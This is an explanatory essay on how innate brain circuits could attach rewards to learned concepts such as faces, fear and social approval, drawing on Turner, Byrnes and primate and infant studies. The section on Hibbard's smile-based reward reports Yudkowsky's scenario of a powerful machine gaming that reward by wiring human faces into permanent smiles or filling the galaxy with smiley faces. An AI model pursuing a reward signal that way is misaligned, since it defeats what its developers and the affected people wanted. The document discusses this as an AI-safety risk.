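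In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) wore welders' masks while raising three macaques by hand. The carers played with the monkeys several times a day, and the monkeys could hear and smell other macaques. Brain scans of four normally raised macaques showed *face patches*, areas of the visual cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects. The monkeys raised without seeing faces had no normal face patches, but they did have areas for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places.

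Arcaro and his colleagues also showed both groups pictures containing both faces and hands. All four normal monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three of the others looked more at the hands. Hands had fed and played with these three, and had probably caused most of the movement around them. The researchers conclude that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces are rewarding in ordinary life.

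On this account, the cortex starts out with a map of the visual field and no areas set aside for particular things. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces keep activating the part of the map that handles the centre of the view, and that part gradually specialises in them. The normally raised monkeys developed face patches at around five to seven months, well after they had begun looking at faces. The map was also normal in the monkeys raised without faces.

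The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Arcaro and colleagues point out that the preference for faces among Sugita's deprived monkeys was not statistically significant, and neither was their ability to tell faces apart. With so few animals, that leaves the question open. The experiments also made different comparisons, and a monkey might find a face more interesting than an object and a hand more interesting than either.

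Even if Sugita's monkeys could tell faces apart, they may not have been born with the ability. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every picture containing a face from the training data of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The trained network could still tell faces apart without significant difficulty, and some of its units still responded mainly to faces, though less exclusively than in an AlexNet trained with faces. Learning about other objects may therefore teach an animal much of what it needs to tell faces apart.

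Timing limits what Arcaro's experiment can show about an inborn cue. The researchers showed the monkeys no pictures of faces until they were 90 days old, to avoid giving them early experience of faces. In human babies, the tendency to follow a face fades by about six weeks, so a similar tendency in the monkeys could have faded before the test. Arcaro and colleagues reply that a predisposition that disappears without experience of faces is weak and hard to distinguish from learning. But a weak predisposition is enough for Morton and Johnson's theory, because Conspec has to work for only a few weeks, while the infant is surrounded by faces.

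The experiment is strong evidence that face patches don't develop without experience and that monkeys have no lasting inborn interest in faces. It is much weaker evidence on whether newborn monkeys briefly turn towards face-like patterns. Sugita's results fit such a tendency but don't establish it, so the best evidence for it still comes from human newborns and chicks.

The monkeys raised without seeing faces later joined groups of other monkeys and got along with them normally. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, the face-responsive areas of their brains never became as strong as in other monkeys. They may have missed a sensitive period, like a chick that hatches with nothing to follow. Or they may have kept looking at hands, and so learned less about faces even when surrounded by them.

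## 2022 to 2026: how fixed circuits can respond to concepts they cannot locate

A baby must come to care about people as well as recognise them, which raises the grounding problem again. Since 2022, several AI safety researchers have tried to work out how genes could connect a learned concept to reward when they cannot locate that concept, partly because developers face a similar problem when they want an AI system to care about something.

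### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that genes cannot directly make people afraid of death. The argument has three premises.

1. People learn abstract concepts such as death during their lives. Turner thinks that the cortex probably starts out with random connections, though the argument might survive without that assumption.
2. A learned concept forms at no predictable place in the brain. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person, to say nothing of the cells that encode one particular idea.
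3. A circuit that genes lay down in advance can only take its input from a predictable place.

So genes cannot build a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death. They also cannot build one for thoughts about seeking power, cheating on a partner, or another person's higher status. They can connect a circuit to the eye, because the cells that carry signals out of the retina are always in the same place. Turner therefore does not object to the idea of an inborn circuit that detects cute faces and triggers reward.

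Turner compares this to the problem facing a developer who wants an AI system to value trees. The system will probably form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody can beforehand write a program that finds the concept and counts the trees.

Turner argues against the proposal that genes could find a concept by its position relative to others. Under this proposal, cells that detect edges might always form in one area, cells that detect shapes in the next, and cells that recognise people a fixed distance further on. Turner's objection is that people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit that relied on the usual layout would connect to the wrong place, yet blind people still care about others. One commenter was not convinced, because neuroscientists know too little about how the brain's physical layout relates to the concepts it encodes.

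Turner first put the chance that evolution had found some way round the problem at under 4%. He raised it to 8% after a conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, then lowered it to 3% in August 2022, partly because of the psychologist Daniel Lehrman's 1950s objection to calling behaviour innate. Chicks peck soon after they hatch, but Kuo, an earlier researcher, had traced the pecking to movements that develop inside the egg, where he would have had no reason to look if he had been content to call it innate.

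### Proxies, examples and the body

Some commenters thought that genes do reach learned concepts, through a simple circuit that stands in for the concept early in life. In imprinting, for example, the chick's crude detector only has to pick out its mother until the chick learns what she looks like. Jealousy might work similarly. Circuits for attraction first fix a person's attention on somebody, and other circuits then detect signs of interest such as gaze, smiling and laughter. Together they might single out the thought that the loved one is attracted to someone else.

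Turner replied that imprinting depends on things a chick can see, which were always accessible. Turner could not think of a proxy that would accompany a thought like "this person is cheating me" reliably enough.

Another commenter suggested that genes could store a few compressed examples of a concept and, once the brain has developed, pick out whichever cells respond to all of them. This might take little information. Suppose a brain has cells for a million candidate concepts, and the cells for each concept respond to a random half of all possible examples. About 1,000 wrong candidates would fit ten examples by chance, about one would fit twenty, and almost certainly none would fit thirty. Real concepts overlap much more. Cells for "tree" and "forest" would respond to nearly the same pictures, so the examples would have to be chosen to tell such concepts apart.

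The commenter thought that even death could work this way, as the thing that follows serious illness and resembles dreamless sleep. Turner objected that genes would have just as much trouble finding "serious illness". Quintin Pope, who had helped Turner develop the argument, added that people don't need an inborn fear of death, because death is obviously bad for everything else they value. He also noted that children often have to learn that death isn't just a long sleep.

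Another objection is that the cortex learns to predict signals about the state of the body, just as it learns to predict sights and sounds. These signals come from circuits for hunger, danger and mating, which animals had long before they had a cortex. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon therefore sets off the old fear response, although no gene specifies what a weapon is. Turner agreed that the original argument should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that this mechanism gives genes any influence over abstract concepts.

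Ngo pointed out that much of the disagreement was about the word "directly". One commenter suggested that genes could build a circuit that stores the face a child sees most often and links it to reward. Turner accepted this, but said it would not locate the child's concept of "family". That hardly matters for the child's behaviour, since the child would still come to love the people who raise it, including adoptive parents. Turner's argument rules out a fixed connection to a concept, but not a circuit that finds the concept through things that correlate with it.

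### A location in the brain

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever guessed at how evolution made people care about their social standing. He pointed out that brain cells in the cortex mostly communicate with their neighbours, so cells that work on the same task end up together in a region, which is in roughly the same place in most people. Evolution might therefore have hard-coded a location, so that a person cares about whatever activates the cells there.

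Sutskever thinks the guess is wrong because some people who had half of their brain removed in childhood still have all the usual regions, now crowded into the remaining half. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, had already mentioned that other senses take over the visual areas of people born blind, and he doubted that these people care any less about whether others like them.

The missing hemispheres rule out a single fixed spot on one side of the brain. They are weaker evidence against a matching pair of spots, because the surgery would leave one in place. But even a reliable location would be too coarse to separate some thoughts that feel very different. In Byrnes's example, hearing from Jun that Xiu thinks you are cute can arouse very different feelings from hearing that Fang does, although the brain builds both thoughts from the same kinds of information and probably in the same regions.

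Any better answer also has to explain two things Sutskever finds striking. He believes these social desires evolved quite recently and appear very reliably, even in people with serious emotional problems.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes's answer relies on dividing the brain into a part that learns and a mostly fixed part, which he calls the steering part. In *Two subsystems*, from his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume to the learning part, including the amygdala, a small region important for fear. The learning part's connections start out random, so at first its output is useless to the animal. In the steering part, one group of cells in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment from the start, producing hunger, making food more rewarding, slowing growth and dulling pain.

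Each part has its own sensory processing. When a mouse sees a dark shape growing larger overhead, which is often a diving bird, a circuit in its brainstem makes it run. This response could not have been genetically wired to cells in the visual cortex, because nothing determines in advance which of them will detect growing dark shapes, or whether any will. But the cortex can learn to recognise something as particular as the smell of one tree, which no inborn detector could have evolved to do.

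On this view, a squirrel's cortex and a person's learn in similar ways, and the two animals end up so different largely because their steering parts reward different things.

The division resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, but Byrnes rejects that theory's claim that evolution added an emotional layer and then a rational one to an old reptile brain. The earliest vertebrates already had a forerunner of the cortex half a billion years ago, and even fruit flies send smells both to a learning centre and to a separate region that Byrnes counts as part of steering.

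### Learning to forecast a flinch

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a later part of the same series, Byrnes explains why genes and learning, the two obvious answers, are each incomplete. Suppose an acquaintance's remark about politics implies that she thinks Byrnes is stupid, and he feels hurt. A genetic explanation has to show how genes could locate that thought and connect it to the feeling, while an explanation based on learning has to identify the signal that marked the connection as correct.

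His solution is to use the inborn reaction itself as the signal. For a fear of spiders, it works like this.

1. Something small and dark scuttles towards a child. A detector in the brainstem fires, and the child flinches.
2. A *learned predictor*, perhaps in the amygdala, receives input from a great many learned concepts. It forecasts whether the child is about to flinch.
3. When the forecast is wrong, the predictor adjusts its connections. Concepts that help to forecast flinching gain influence, and the others lose it.
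4. The predictor's output runs back to the brainstem along a route that genes have fixed. A strong enough forecast can trigger the reaction even if the detector has not fired.

The concept "spider" can form anywhere in the cortex, because the predictor identifies it by when it is active. Only the predictor's output needs a fixed location.

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, presented this as an answer to Sutskever in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Patel asked how the predictor could respond to someone saying "there's a spider on your back", since nobody had trained it on that sentence. Marblestone answered that the predictor has different inputs from the detector, which responds only to shapes and movements. The predictor responds to concepts, and the concept "spider" becomes active whether a person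 sees a spider, hears the word or opens a book about spiders.

The theory also fits what Sutskever found striking. A predictor would find the concept of social standing wherever it formed, even in a brain with one hemisphere, as long as the steering part was intact. New social desires could evolve quickly if the predictors already existed and only the steering part had to change.

A forecast that triggers a reaction can seem to confirm itself. If a child flinches because it expects to flinch, the predictor was right. Byrnes's account of small children who fear strangers suggests how such a predictor can still be corrected. At first the child is frightened because an unfamiliar adult is close, and the predictor learns to forecast fear. But the stranger stays, brings out a toy and does nothing bad. Other circuits and predictors now promote relaxing and playing, and once they outweigh the fear,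 the fear predictor's forecast is wrong and it can learn from the error.

### Spiders and daydreams

A predictor also has to assign credit among the concepts that were active. In an earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears in the corner of his eye. Learning that thoughts of Taylor Swift predict spiders would not help him.

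Suppose the predictor adds up a weight for each active concept, and corrects the weights by the same kind of rule that Rescorla and Wagner proposed for cues:

prediction = sum of the weights of the active concepts

change in each active weight = α × (reaction − prediction)

The reaction is 1 when a spider appears, both weights start at 0, and the step size α is 0.25. If the daydream is active every time a spider appears, the prediction after the first spider is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the error on the second spider is 0.5. The two weights keep rising by the same amount as each other, and their sum approaches 1. If the spider instead forces the daydream out of the child's mind, and the predictor learns only from what the child is attending to, only the "spider" weight rises.

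| Spiders seen | "Spider", daydream still active | Daydream | "Spider", with forced attention | Daydream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Eventually | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

Without forced attention, the child would react half as strongly as it should to a spider that appeared at any other time, and would feel uneasy whenever it thought about the singer. If the predictor could learn from daydreams, those without spiders would gradually correct this. The first would lower the daydream's weight from 0.5 to 0.38. Forced attention prevents these mistakes, but if the predictor learns only while the child attends to what it sees, a false association that still forms will persist however many harmless daydreams follow.

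Byrnes removed the example from the May 2026 revision of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* because he had described it poorly and it distracted from his main point. He still thinks the problem is real and that the brain solves it roughly this way, partly by briefly pausing the activity of certain brain cells whenever something grabs attention.

A commenter objected that attention is not selective enough. If a spider lands on an old exercise bike in a dark basement, a person attends to the bike too, but doesn't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes replied that the person does learn some fear of the bike, but too little to notice. The predictor spreads its credit over this bike, this basement and this lighting, so a different bike in a bright gym produces hardly any reaction. Seeing five spiders on five different bikes would make the fear noticeable, and seeing a series of bikes without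 spiders would remove it.

That reply is consistent with the rule above, but it makes forced attention less important. After seeing many spiders and many bikes, a person would eventually assign the credit correctly anyway. Forced attention mainly makes this learning faster, which matters most for reactions that a person has few chances to learn.

### Other people's feelings

A child can see a spider but not a friend's disappointment. Byrnes's explanation begins with the overlap between different thoughts. "My stomach is getting punched" and "his stomach is getting punched" share some brain cells, so a predictor that has learned to forecast a cringe from the first thought will respond weakly to the second. This gives the brainstem information about another person's feelings in a form it can use.

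This works only if the brainstem can tell the signal apart from the person's own feelings and the predictor doesn't unlearn its response. Whenever someone watches another person in pain, their own body signals no pain, so the predictor has apparently made a mistake. If the thought of another's pain activated the concept fully, a predictor with α at 0.25 would lose a quarter of its remaining response each time, and after ten times in a row it would have about 6% of its original response left.

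The May 2026 version solves both problems by controlling attention.

1. A child learns concepts for its own bodily feelings and connects them to outward signs. It feels pleased, for example, and notices that it is smiling.
2. A predictor learns which of these concepts go with real pleasure in the child's own body. It learns only while the child is paying attention to its body.
3. When the child sees or hears somebody else, a reflex in the steering part briefly draws its attention away from its own body and towards that person. Its concepts for feelings no longer have to match what it feels, so the other person's smile can activate "pleasure".
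4. The predictor responds to "pleasure" as usual, but does not learn. A gate lets its signal through only during the reflex, so the steering part can treat it as the other person's pleasure.

The process is involuntary and takes a fraction of a second, so it is much more limited than what people usually mean by empathy. It can also lead to malice. In Byrnes's sketch, the steering part roughly tracks whether someone is a friend or an enemy, and makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and an enemy's pleasure unpleasant. He derives the desire for approval from the same circuit.

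The theory implies that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. No brainstem circuit can use the fact that a friend is looking at a saxophone. But the brainstem does have circuits for pain, goosebumps and a racing heart, so a signal about any of these can set off a further reaction.

One commenter thought the overlap between concepts would have to be very exact, because if "she's happy" made people feel good, they could reward themselves all day by telling themselves that everyone was happy. Byrnes replied that people cannot believe whatever they like. Someone sitting at a desk in Boston can't believe that they are diving off Madagascar. He also thinks that wishing Sally were happy activates different cells from believing that she is. He declined to say why, because it would mean publishing details of brain algorithms that he prefers to keep private,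 so nobody else can check that part of his answer.

The same commenter suggested that people have inborn detectors for facial expressions. Byrnes thinks this cannot be the main explanation, since blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. However, blind people could rely on similar detectors for tone of voice. A laugh or a cry is a fairly simple sound, and an inborn reaction to it would not require the listener to feel what the other person feels.

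Experiments on rats leave the same two possibilities open. Byrnes cites evidence that rats will free another rat from a trap, but only if they are on friendly terms with it. The rescuers may be responding to how the trapped rat seems to feel. Or, as he admits, happy rats may make a certain squeak that other rats find rewarding.

### How much of this has support

Byrnes describes his account of the brain's two parts, the inborn detectors and the learned predictors, as "rock-solid in my mind". He feels "pretty good" about the role of attention and, with less certainty, the reading of other people's feelings. He considers his proposed circuits for particular social instincts much more speculative, and oversimplified at best. The preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (May 2026) is similarly tentative, calling itself a sketch. It combines existing research on the brainstem, the amygdala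 and attention, and reports no new experiment.

His ranking roughly matches the evidence. Animals that salivate at a light before food arrives are predicting an inborn reaction from a learned cue, which is a simple version of what a learned predictor does. Nobody has yet recorded a predictor that learns from an animal's own feelings and then predicts another animal's.

Marblestone reviewed the biology in an essay for Asterisk. He is sympathetic to the theory, having proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain. He cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution put its detailed instructions there and left the cortex to learn. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might require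 many cell types even if the brain had nothing like a learned predictor.

Fruit flies offer closer evidence, because they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which sends signals to its own compartments of the fly's learning centre. This looks like many separate predictors, each with its own training signal, and it shows that a brain can train many predictors side by side. However, a fly's predictors work on things like smells, not on anything as abstract as status.

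Songbirds show that reward can depend on something the animal has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons respond according to how close each note comes to the memorised one, and these responses stop when it sings to a mate. No gene could specify the song, so the reward must draw on the bird's memory. Songbirds have specialised brain areas for song, which may have given evolution a fairly predictable place to connect the reward circuit, but no equivalent area is known for friendship in people.

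Research on the hypothalamus also supports an inborn basis for some social drives. Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified cells in mice that help make isolation unpleasant and make company more attractive afterwards. These experiments support the steering part of the theory better than the learned part, because they don't show how the cells come to respond to a particular friend.

Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details". He told Patel that it is very speculative and that it is hard to say exactly what the next experiment should be. As a precedent for simple signals that teach complex concepts, he mentions the model that learned to find hands and follow gaze, but that is also a computer model.

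### Were some concepts inborn all along?

Turner and Byrnes both assume that the cortex has to learn its concepts. If evolution instead built specialised modules for concepts such as "rival", "cheat" or "kin", each module would have a known location where a reward could connect to it. *Cortical Instinct Theory* similarly proposes that the human neocortex produces its own complex and abstract instincts, which grew out of older and simpler ones. Byrnes accepts that rejecting the idea of a cortex that learns from scratch is a possible answer, but he thinks it is the wrong one.

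The case for modules is stronger than the evidence from blind people and the hemisphere patients suggests. People everywhere care about status and kin, and these desires appear early in childhood. A module could also have copies on both sides of the brain, or develop wherever its inputs arrive. One of Turner's commenters suggested a compromise, in which people are born with a coarse world model that already contains the concept "other people". In this view, rewards attach to the model's concepts, and learning fills in the detail.

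However, universal traits are not always inborn. The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer, varies in strength between societies, although it was a textbook example of perception that experience cannot change. When Segall and colleagues compared 16 societies in 1966, American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers of the Kalahari hardly saw the illusion. The monkeys that grew up without seeing faces did not develop normal face patches, which also suggests that universal traits can depend on experience.

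Modules would also leave part of the problem unsolved. Evolution cannot have supplied a module for "admired scientist", only for something like "high-ranking member of my group", so the brain would still have to learn that a certain physicist belongs in that category. A learned predictor could make that connection, so each view may be right about part of the system.

### Experiments that could decide

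Byrnes suggests tracing the outgoing connections of the inborn face detector in the brainstem and testing each group of cells they reach, to see whether any triggers the reflex that shifts attention to another person. He also thinks a complete wiring map of a mouse brain is possible within years. The map would show whether many groups of cells receive a teaching signal from the steering part of the brain and send a forecast back to it, as he predicts. Marblestone proposes comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts.

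To test whether the brain uses modules or predictors, researchers could artificially trigger an inborn reaction in a mouse whenever it sees pictures from an arbitrary category that wild mice never encounter. If Byrnes is right, cells in the amygdala or nearby should come to predict the reaction, and new pictures from the category should set it off. Silencing those cells should abolish the learned response but leave the inborn one intact. If the brain relies on modules, mice should learn about the arbitrary category much less well than about predators or other mice. The researchers would have to ensure that the mice paid equal attention to everything being compared, since an inborn tendency to look at predators would also make predators easier to learn about.

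To test whether animals read others' feelings through their own, an experiment needs a sign of feeling that no inborn detector could recognise. For example, a rat could learn that a blue light comes on whenever it gets a mild shock. It would then see a blue light come on over the cage of another rat that it could not hear or smell because of a barrier. The experiment would also need trials with the light over an empty cage, to rule out fear of the light itself. If the rat worked to turn the light off for a friendly neighbour, but not for a hostile one or over an empty cage, an inborn response to squeaks could not explain its behaviour.

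## 2001 to 2026: from smiles to social standing

If people can go from wanting smiles, a simple sign of approval, to wanting something as abstract as a good reputation among colleagues, perhaps an AI system could too. Bill Hibbard proposed something close to this in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that rules would never control a machine much cleverer than people, because it would search them for loopholes. In his view, the machine should want people to be happy instead. Developers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then hard-wire the result into a more intelligent machine as its source of reward.

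Hibbard foresaw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die to raise the average, so he wanted the machine to value each person as a mother values each of her children. He also wanted it to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and to have no interests of its own.

### Tiny smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, objected to this reward on a mailing list in 2003 (quoted in Hibbard, 2003, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*). He argued that a machine could satisfy it with a drug that makes people euphoric, or with quintillions of tiny mechanical mannequins. The machine would seem to work properly until it had the physical power to do either. In a draft book chapter three years later, he replaced the mannequins with molecular pictures of smiley faces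 that filled the galaxy.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this a contradiction because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. He added in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that by the time anyone could build such a machine, its hard-wired recognition of human expressions would be more accurate than a person's.

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), replied that telling the two apart is easy but irrelevant. The machine has to decide whether a smiley face belongs with the smiles in its training examples, and the examples do not determine the answer. For example, four black or white pixels can form 16 pictures, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort those pictures into smiles and everything else. After a teacher has labelled ten of the pictures, 2⁶ = 64 ways of sorting still fit every label. For each of the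 six remaining pictures, half of these 64 count it as a smile and half do not. With pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, the number of sortings is 2 to the power of 2^65,536, and no teacher could label enough pictures to come close to singling out one.

The sum shows that examples alone are not enough, but a learner may still choose well. Real learners favour some ways of sorting over others from the start, and image classifiers often label new pictures correctly after seeing a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so Hibbard could reasonably hope that a good classifier would reject smiley faces.

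Yudkowsky's other objection is harder to answer. Even if the evaluator recognised human smiles perfectly, a powerful machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. Better recognition would not prevent this, because the smiles would be real. In a later comment, Yudkowsky added that a machine that could tell smiles from happiness would still pursue smiles, because smiles had earned it reward.

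By 2004 Hibbard had changed the proposal. The machine would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and agreement from the people it currently recognised would reinforce that learning. Hibbard compared this to how people keep learning to read one another. Yudkowsky expected the machine to make vast numbers of things that resembled a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

### What a smile is worth

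People also find smiles rewarding, but most show no interest in filling a galaxy with smiley faces. One possible reason is that the reward for smiles, unlike the reward for sweetness, is not built in. In *Dynamic facial expressions of emotions are discriminated at birth* (2018), Addabbo, Longhi and colleagues showed 18 two-day-old babies a video of a woman breaking into a smile beside one of her grimacing in disgust. The babies looked at the smile for 69 seconds on average and at the grimace for 79, a difference that could easily be chance. Other newborns watched one expression until they lost interest, then looked longer at the other, so babies can tell the two apart. In earlier experiments with photographs, newborns looked longer at a happy face than a fearful one, but the bright row of teeth may have attracted them.

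Even at three and a half months, babies' preference for smiles depends on whose face they see. *Face Gender Influences the Looking Preference for Smiling Expressions* (Bayet, Quinn and colleagues, 2015) found that 25 babies looked longer at smiling women than at women with neutral faces, but longer at men with neutral faces than at smiling men. One would expect roughly this pattern if babies learn to like smiles from the people who look after them, and those people are mostly women.

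In *Infants Time Their Smiles to Make Their Moms Smile*, Ruvolo, Messinger and Movellan (2015) tried to work out what babies want when they smile. They observed 13 mothers and babies every week from the age of 4 weeks to 17 weeks. For each of four possible goals, such as both partners smiling or only the mother smiling, they calculated the best moments for a baby to smile and compared these with the moments the baby chose. The behavior of 11 of the 13 babies best matched the goal of having only the mother smile. Ten of the 13 mothers behaved as if they wanted both to smile. The babies still smiled now and then, because a mother would soon stop smiling at a baby that never did.

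The researchers then programmed a childlike robot to time its smiles as the babies did, and it played smiling games with 32 students. With this timing, the students spent more time smiling while the robot wasn't smiling than they did when it copied their smiles, replayed its smiles from an earlier session, or mixed the babies' timing with copying. This result supports the analysis, though the analysis compared only four goals. A baby might also stop smiling just to calm down.

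Within a few months of birth, babies respond differently depending on who is smiling at them. Salvadori, Messinger and colleagues (2026), in *Smiling in time*, filmed 58 babies at four and eight months. Strangers started smiling more readily than the babies' mothers and smiled for longer, but the babies were more likely to return their mother's smile.

Adults will give up money for a smile. Bangor University's *Researchers measure the value of a smile* describes an experiment by Danielle Shore and Erin Heerey, published in 2011, in which students played a game against computerised opponents. Some opponents smiled genuinely, with wrinkles at the corners of the eyes, and others smiled politely. Given a choice of opponent, the students preferred genuine smilers even if they paid out less often. Shore and Heerey put the value of one genuine smile at just over a third of a penny.

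Heerey, Clerke and colleagues (2024), in *The subjective value of genuine smiles guides real-world social behaviour*, give the details of a later version played for Canadian cents. Players won 2 cents on 80% of rounds against some faces and on 60% against others. Some faces smiled when the player won, and others stayed neutral while a line of text announced the win. A player who finds a smiling face that pays 60% of the time exactly as attractive as a neutral one that pays 80% values each smile at *s* cents, where

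0.6 × (2 + *s*) = 0.8 × 2

so *s* is about 0.67. Players who valued genuine smiles more were also quicker to return them in a real conversation. In a search task, the faces that had smiled at these players distracted them more, even though every face was now neutral. The faces had gained value much as Wolfe's chips did.

The smiles in this game were photographs of actors who would never know that the player existed, so a player who gave up money to see one was buying something much like Yudkowsky's smiley face. People seem to have the weakness he described, but a smile was worth only a third of a penny to them, so the desire to see one rarely outweighs anything else they want.

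### Why the smile does not become the goal

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope call their explanation shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises it with the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. This builds an inclination towards the friendship. Byrnes takes a similar view in *Social drives 1*, where a desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself. Children don't think about making tiny sculptures just before somebody smiles at them, so they don't come to want sculptures.

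This explains a child's early preferences better than an adult's. An adult knows that photographs of smiling people are pleasant and very easy to get. If the evaluator scored any smile, experience should gradually lead adults to prefer the photographs, just as it led to a preference for sweet food in the example of the hundred foods.

But the score for a smile depends partly on what a person thinks it means. In *The subjective value of a smile alters social behaviour*, some participants expected to meet a partner who would reject them. Genuine smiles kept their value for these people, but polite smiles went from mildly attractive to unattractive, even though only the participants' beliefs had changed.

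Caring about another person's happiness can also begin with an unrelated reward. The University of Southern California's Dornsife College reports that people came to care more about someone after repeatedly receiving rewards when that person was joyful, and that this lasted after the rewards stopped. So adults may value a smile partly because of what has come with smiles before.

### Approval Reward, step by step

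In 2025 Byrnes proposed that the inborn reward is for another person having good feelings towards us, and that a smile is only one sign of those feelings. He calls this reward *Approval Reward*. It uses the circuit described in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, in which learned predictors send the brainstem signals about how another person seems to feel.

1. Sam and Zoe are paying attention to each other, and she looks delighted. Sam's predictors register her pleasure, and the steering part of his brain turns it into reward.
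2. The size of the reward depends on who she is. It is large if Sam regards her as a friend and she matters to him, and close to nothing if she is a passing stranger.
3. Sam comes to want whatever he had in mind at that moment, such as being helpful to Zoe or being someone she likes.
4. The predictors also respond to situations that resemble this one. Sam gets some reward when a stranger praises him on an internet forum, and a little when he merely imagines Zoe hearing about something he has done.
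5. He gets into the habit of imagining how he looks to people he admires. When he likes what he sees, he feels pride.
6. He starts to follow the norms of those people when he is alone, because breaking them brings to mind how they would react.

In rough terms, the reward is a product:

reward = friendliness × importance × how the other person seems to feel about Sam

Friendliness is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If Zoe's friendliness is 0.8 and her importance is 0.9, her delight (+1) gives Sam a reward of 0.72. The same delight from a stranger with friendliness 0.1 and importance 0.3 gives him 0.03. If a rival has friendliness −0.5 and importance 0.8, the rival's disgust (−1) gives Sam +0.4, so annoying a rival is rewarding. Byrnes suspects that the brain handles friends and enemies with two groups of cells that suppress each other, which would make the change from friend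 to enemy more abrupt than these numbers suggest.

The fourth step distinguishes the theory from conditioned reinforcement. A token loses its value once the grapes stop, but on Byrnes's account imagined approval triggers the inborn reward itself. This reward is much weaker than the one from real approval, but Byrnes guesses that some people seek it 10,000 times a day. If each time were worth a hundredth of a real compliment, the daily total would equal a hundred compliments, though nobody has measured either number.

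This could explain why Allport's craftsman never does shoddy work. He would get a small, hidden reward whenever he pictured another craftsman looking at the joint he had just cut. In Byrnes's own example, he feels a strong urge to reread one of his posts after someone important to him praises it, and he thinks he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph as he rereads.

What someone regards as their real self can depend on whose approval they value. Byrnes describes a person who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. Among friends who admire walkers, this person will say they meant to walk but were too addicted to their book. Among bookish friends, they will say they meant to read but were too restless. Approval also explains why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore the norms of 40-year-olds.

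Norms keep some of their force even when nobody can find out about a violation. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out does not immediately remove the fear.

The theory relies on cells that nobody has found, and it may also explain too much. One reader complained that it can explain almost anything, since Byrnes applies it even to saving up for a car, and asked what it predicts that other theories do not. Byrnes does make one fairly specific claim. He thinks sociopaths have unusually low bodily arousal, which would weaken approval and sympathy but leave hunger at normal strength.

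### Punishing other people's lies

Another reader accepted that Approval Reward could make people honest if their friends admire honesty, but doubted that it could make them punish liars. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty, and they will do so only if they have already seen people punish what they dislike. If nobody in a group had ever punished anyone, nobody would expect approval for it, so nobody would start. People also punish harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes, so sympathy for victims cannot fully explain why people punish.

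Byrnes answered with a theory in two stages. First, people get angry for ordinary reasons. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth argues for sushi, and Alice starts to treat Beth as an enemy because Beth is making her evening worse. People see many such quarrels and learn that anger at a person usually means dislike of what that person is doing. Second, once people have learned this, anger can serve as a signal. If Carol admires Doris, and Doris values honesty, Carol can show that she values it too by getting angry with Ella for lying.

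The reader found this plausible, provided that Byrnes could explain how someone comes to see a friend as an enemy, which he had not yet worked out. In this answer Byrnes concedes the main point, because the anger in the first stage does not come from approval. Approval Reward can spread the habit of punishing and attach it to almost any norm, but another motive has to start the habit.

### Did evolution succeed with status?

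In a 2024 post, Eli Tyre, who works on the risks of AI, argued that the desire for status should change how people see evolution because it does not fit a common argument in AI safety. According to that argument, evolution selected people for leaving descendants but could give them only crude substitutes for that goal, such as a taste for sugar and sex, and contraception then let people have sex without leaving descendants. The signs of status vary widely, from money to military success to how often other scientists cite a person's work. People recognise it in all these forms, may plan for decades to get it, and seek it even on forums where they never see a face.

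Tyre contrasts this with male sexual preferences. A man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile does not find her less attractive, which suggests that evolution gave him a list of attractive visible features. No such list would cover the signs of status. Tyre later called the post badly written and narrowed the claim to say that evolution somehow connected people's ability to plan with an abstract concept that each person has to learn, though it did not make them pursue genetic fitness.

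Many readers objected that evolution never aimed at status. If a training process happens to produce a machine that wants paperclips, and further training makes it better at getting them, that should not count as a success for the process. The hard part for a developer is choosing the goal. Tyre agreed that a system that robustly pursues the wrong thing is a failure, but was still impressed that evolution could attach planning to any learned concept.

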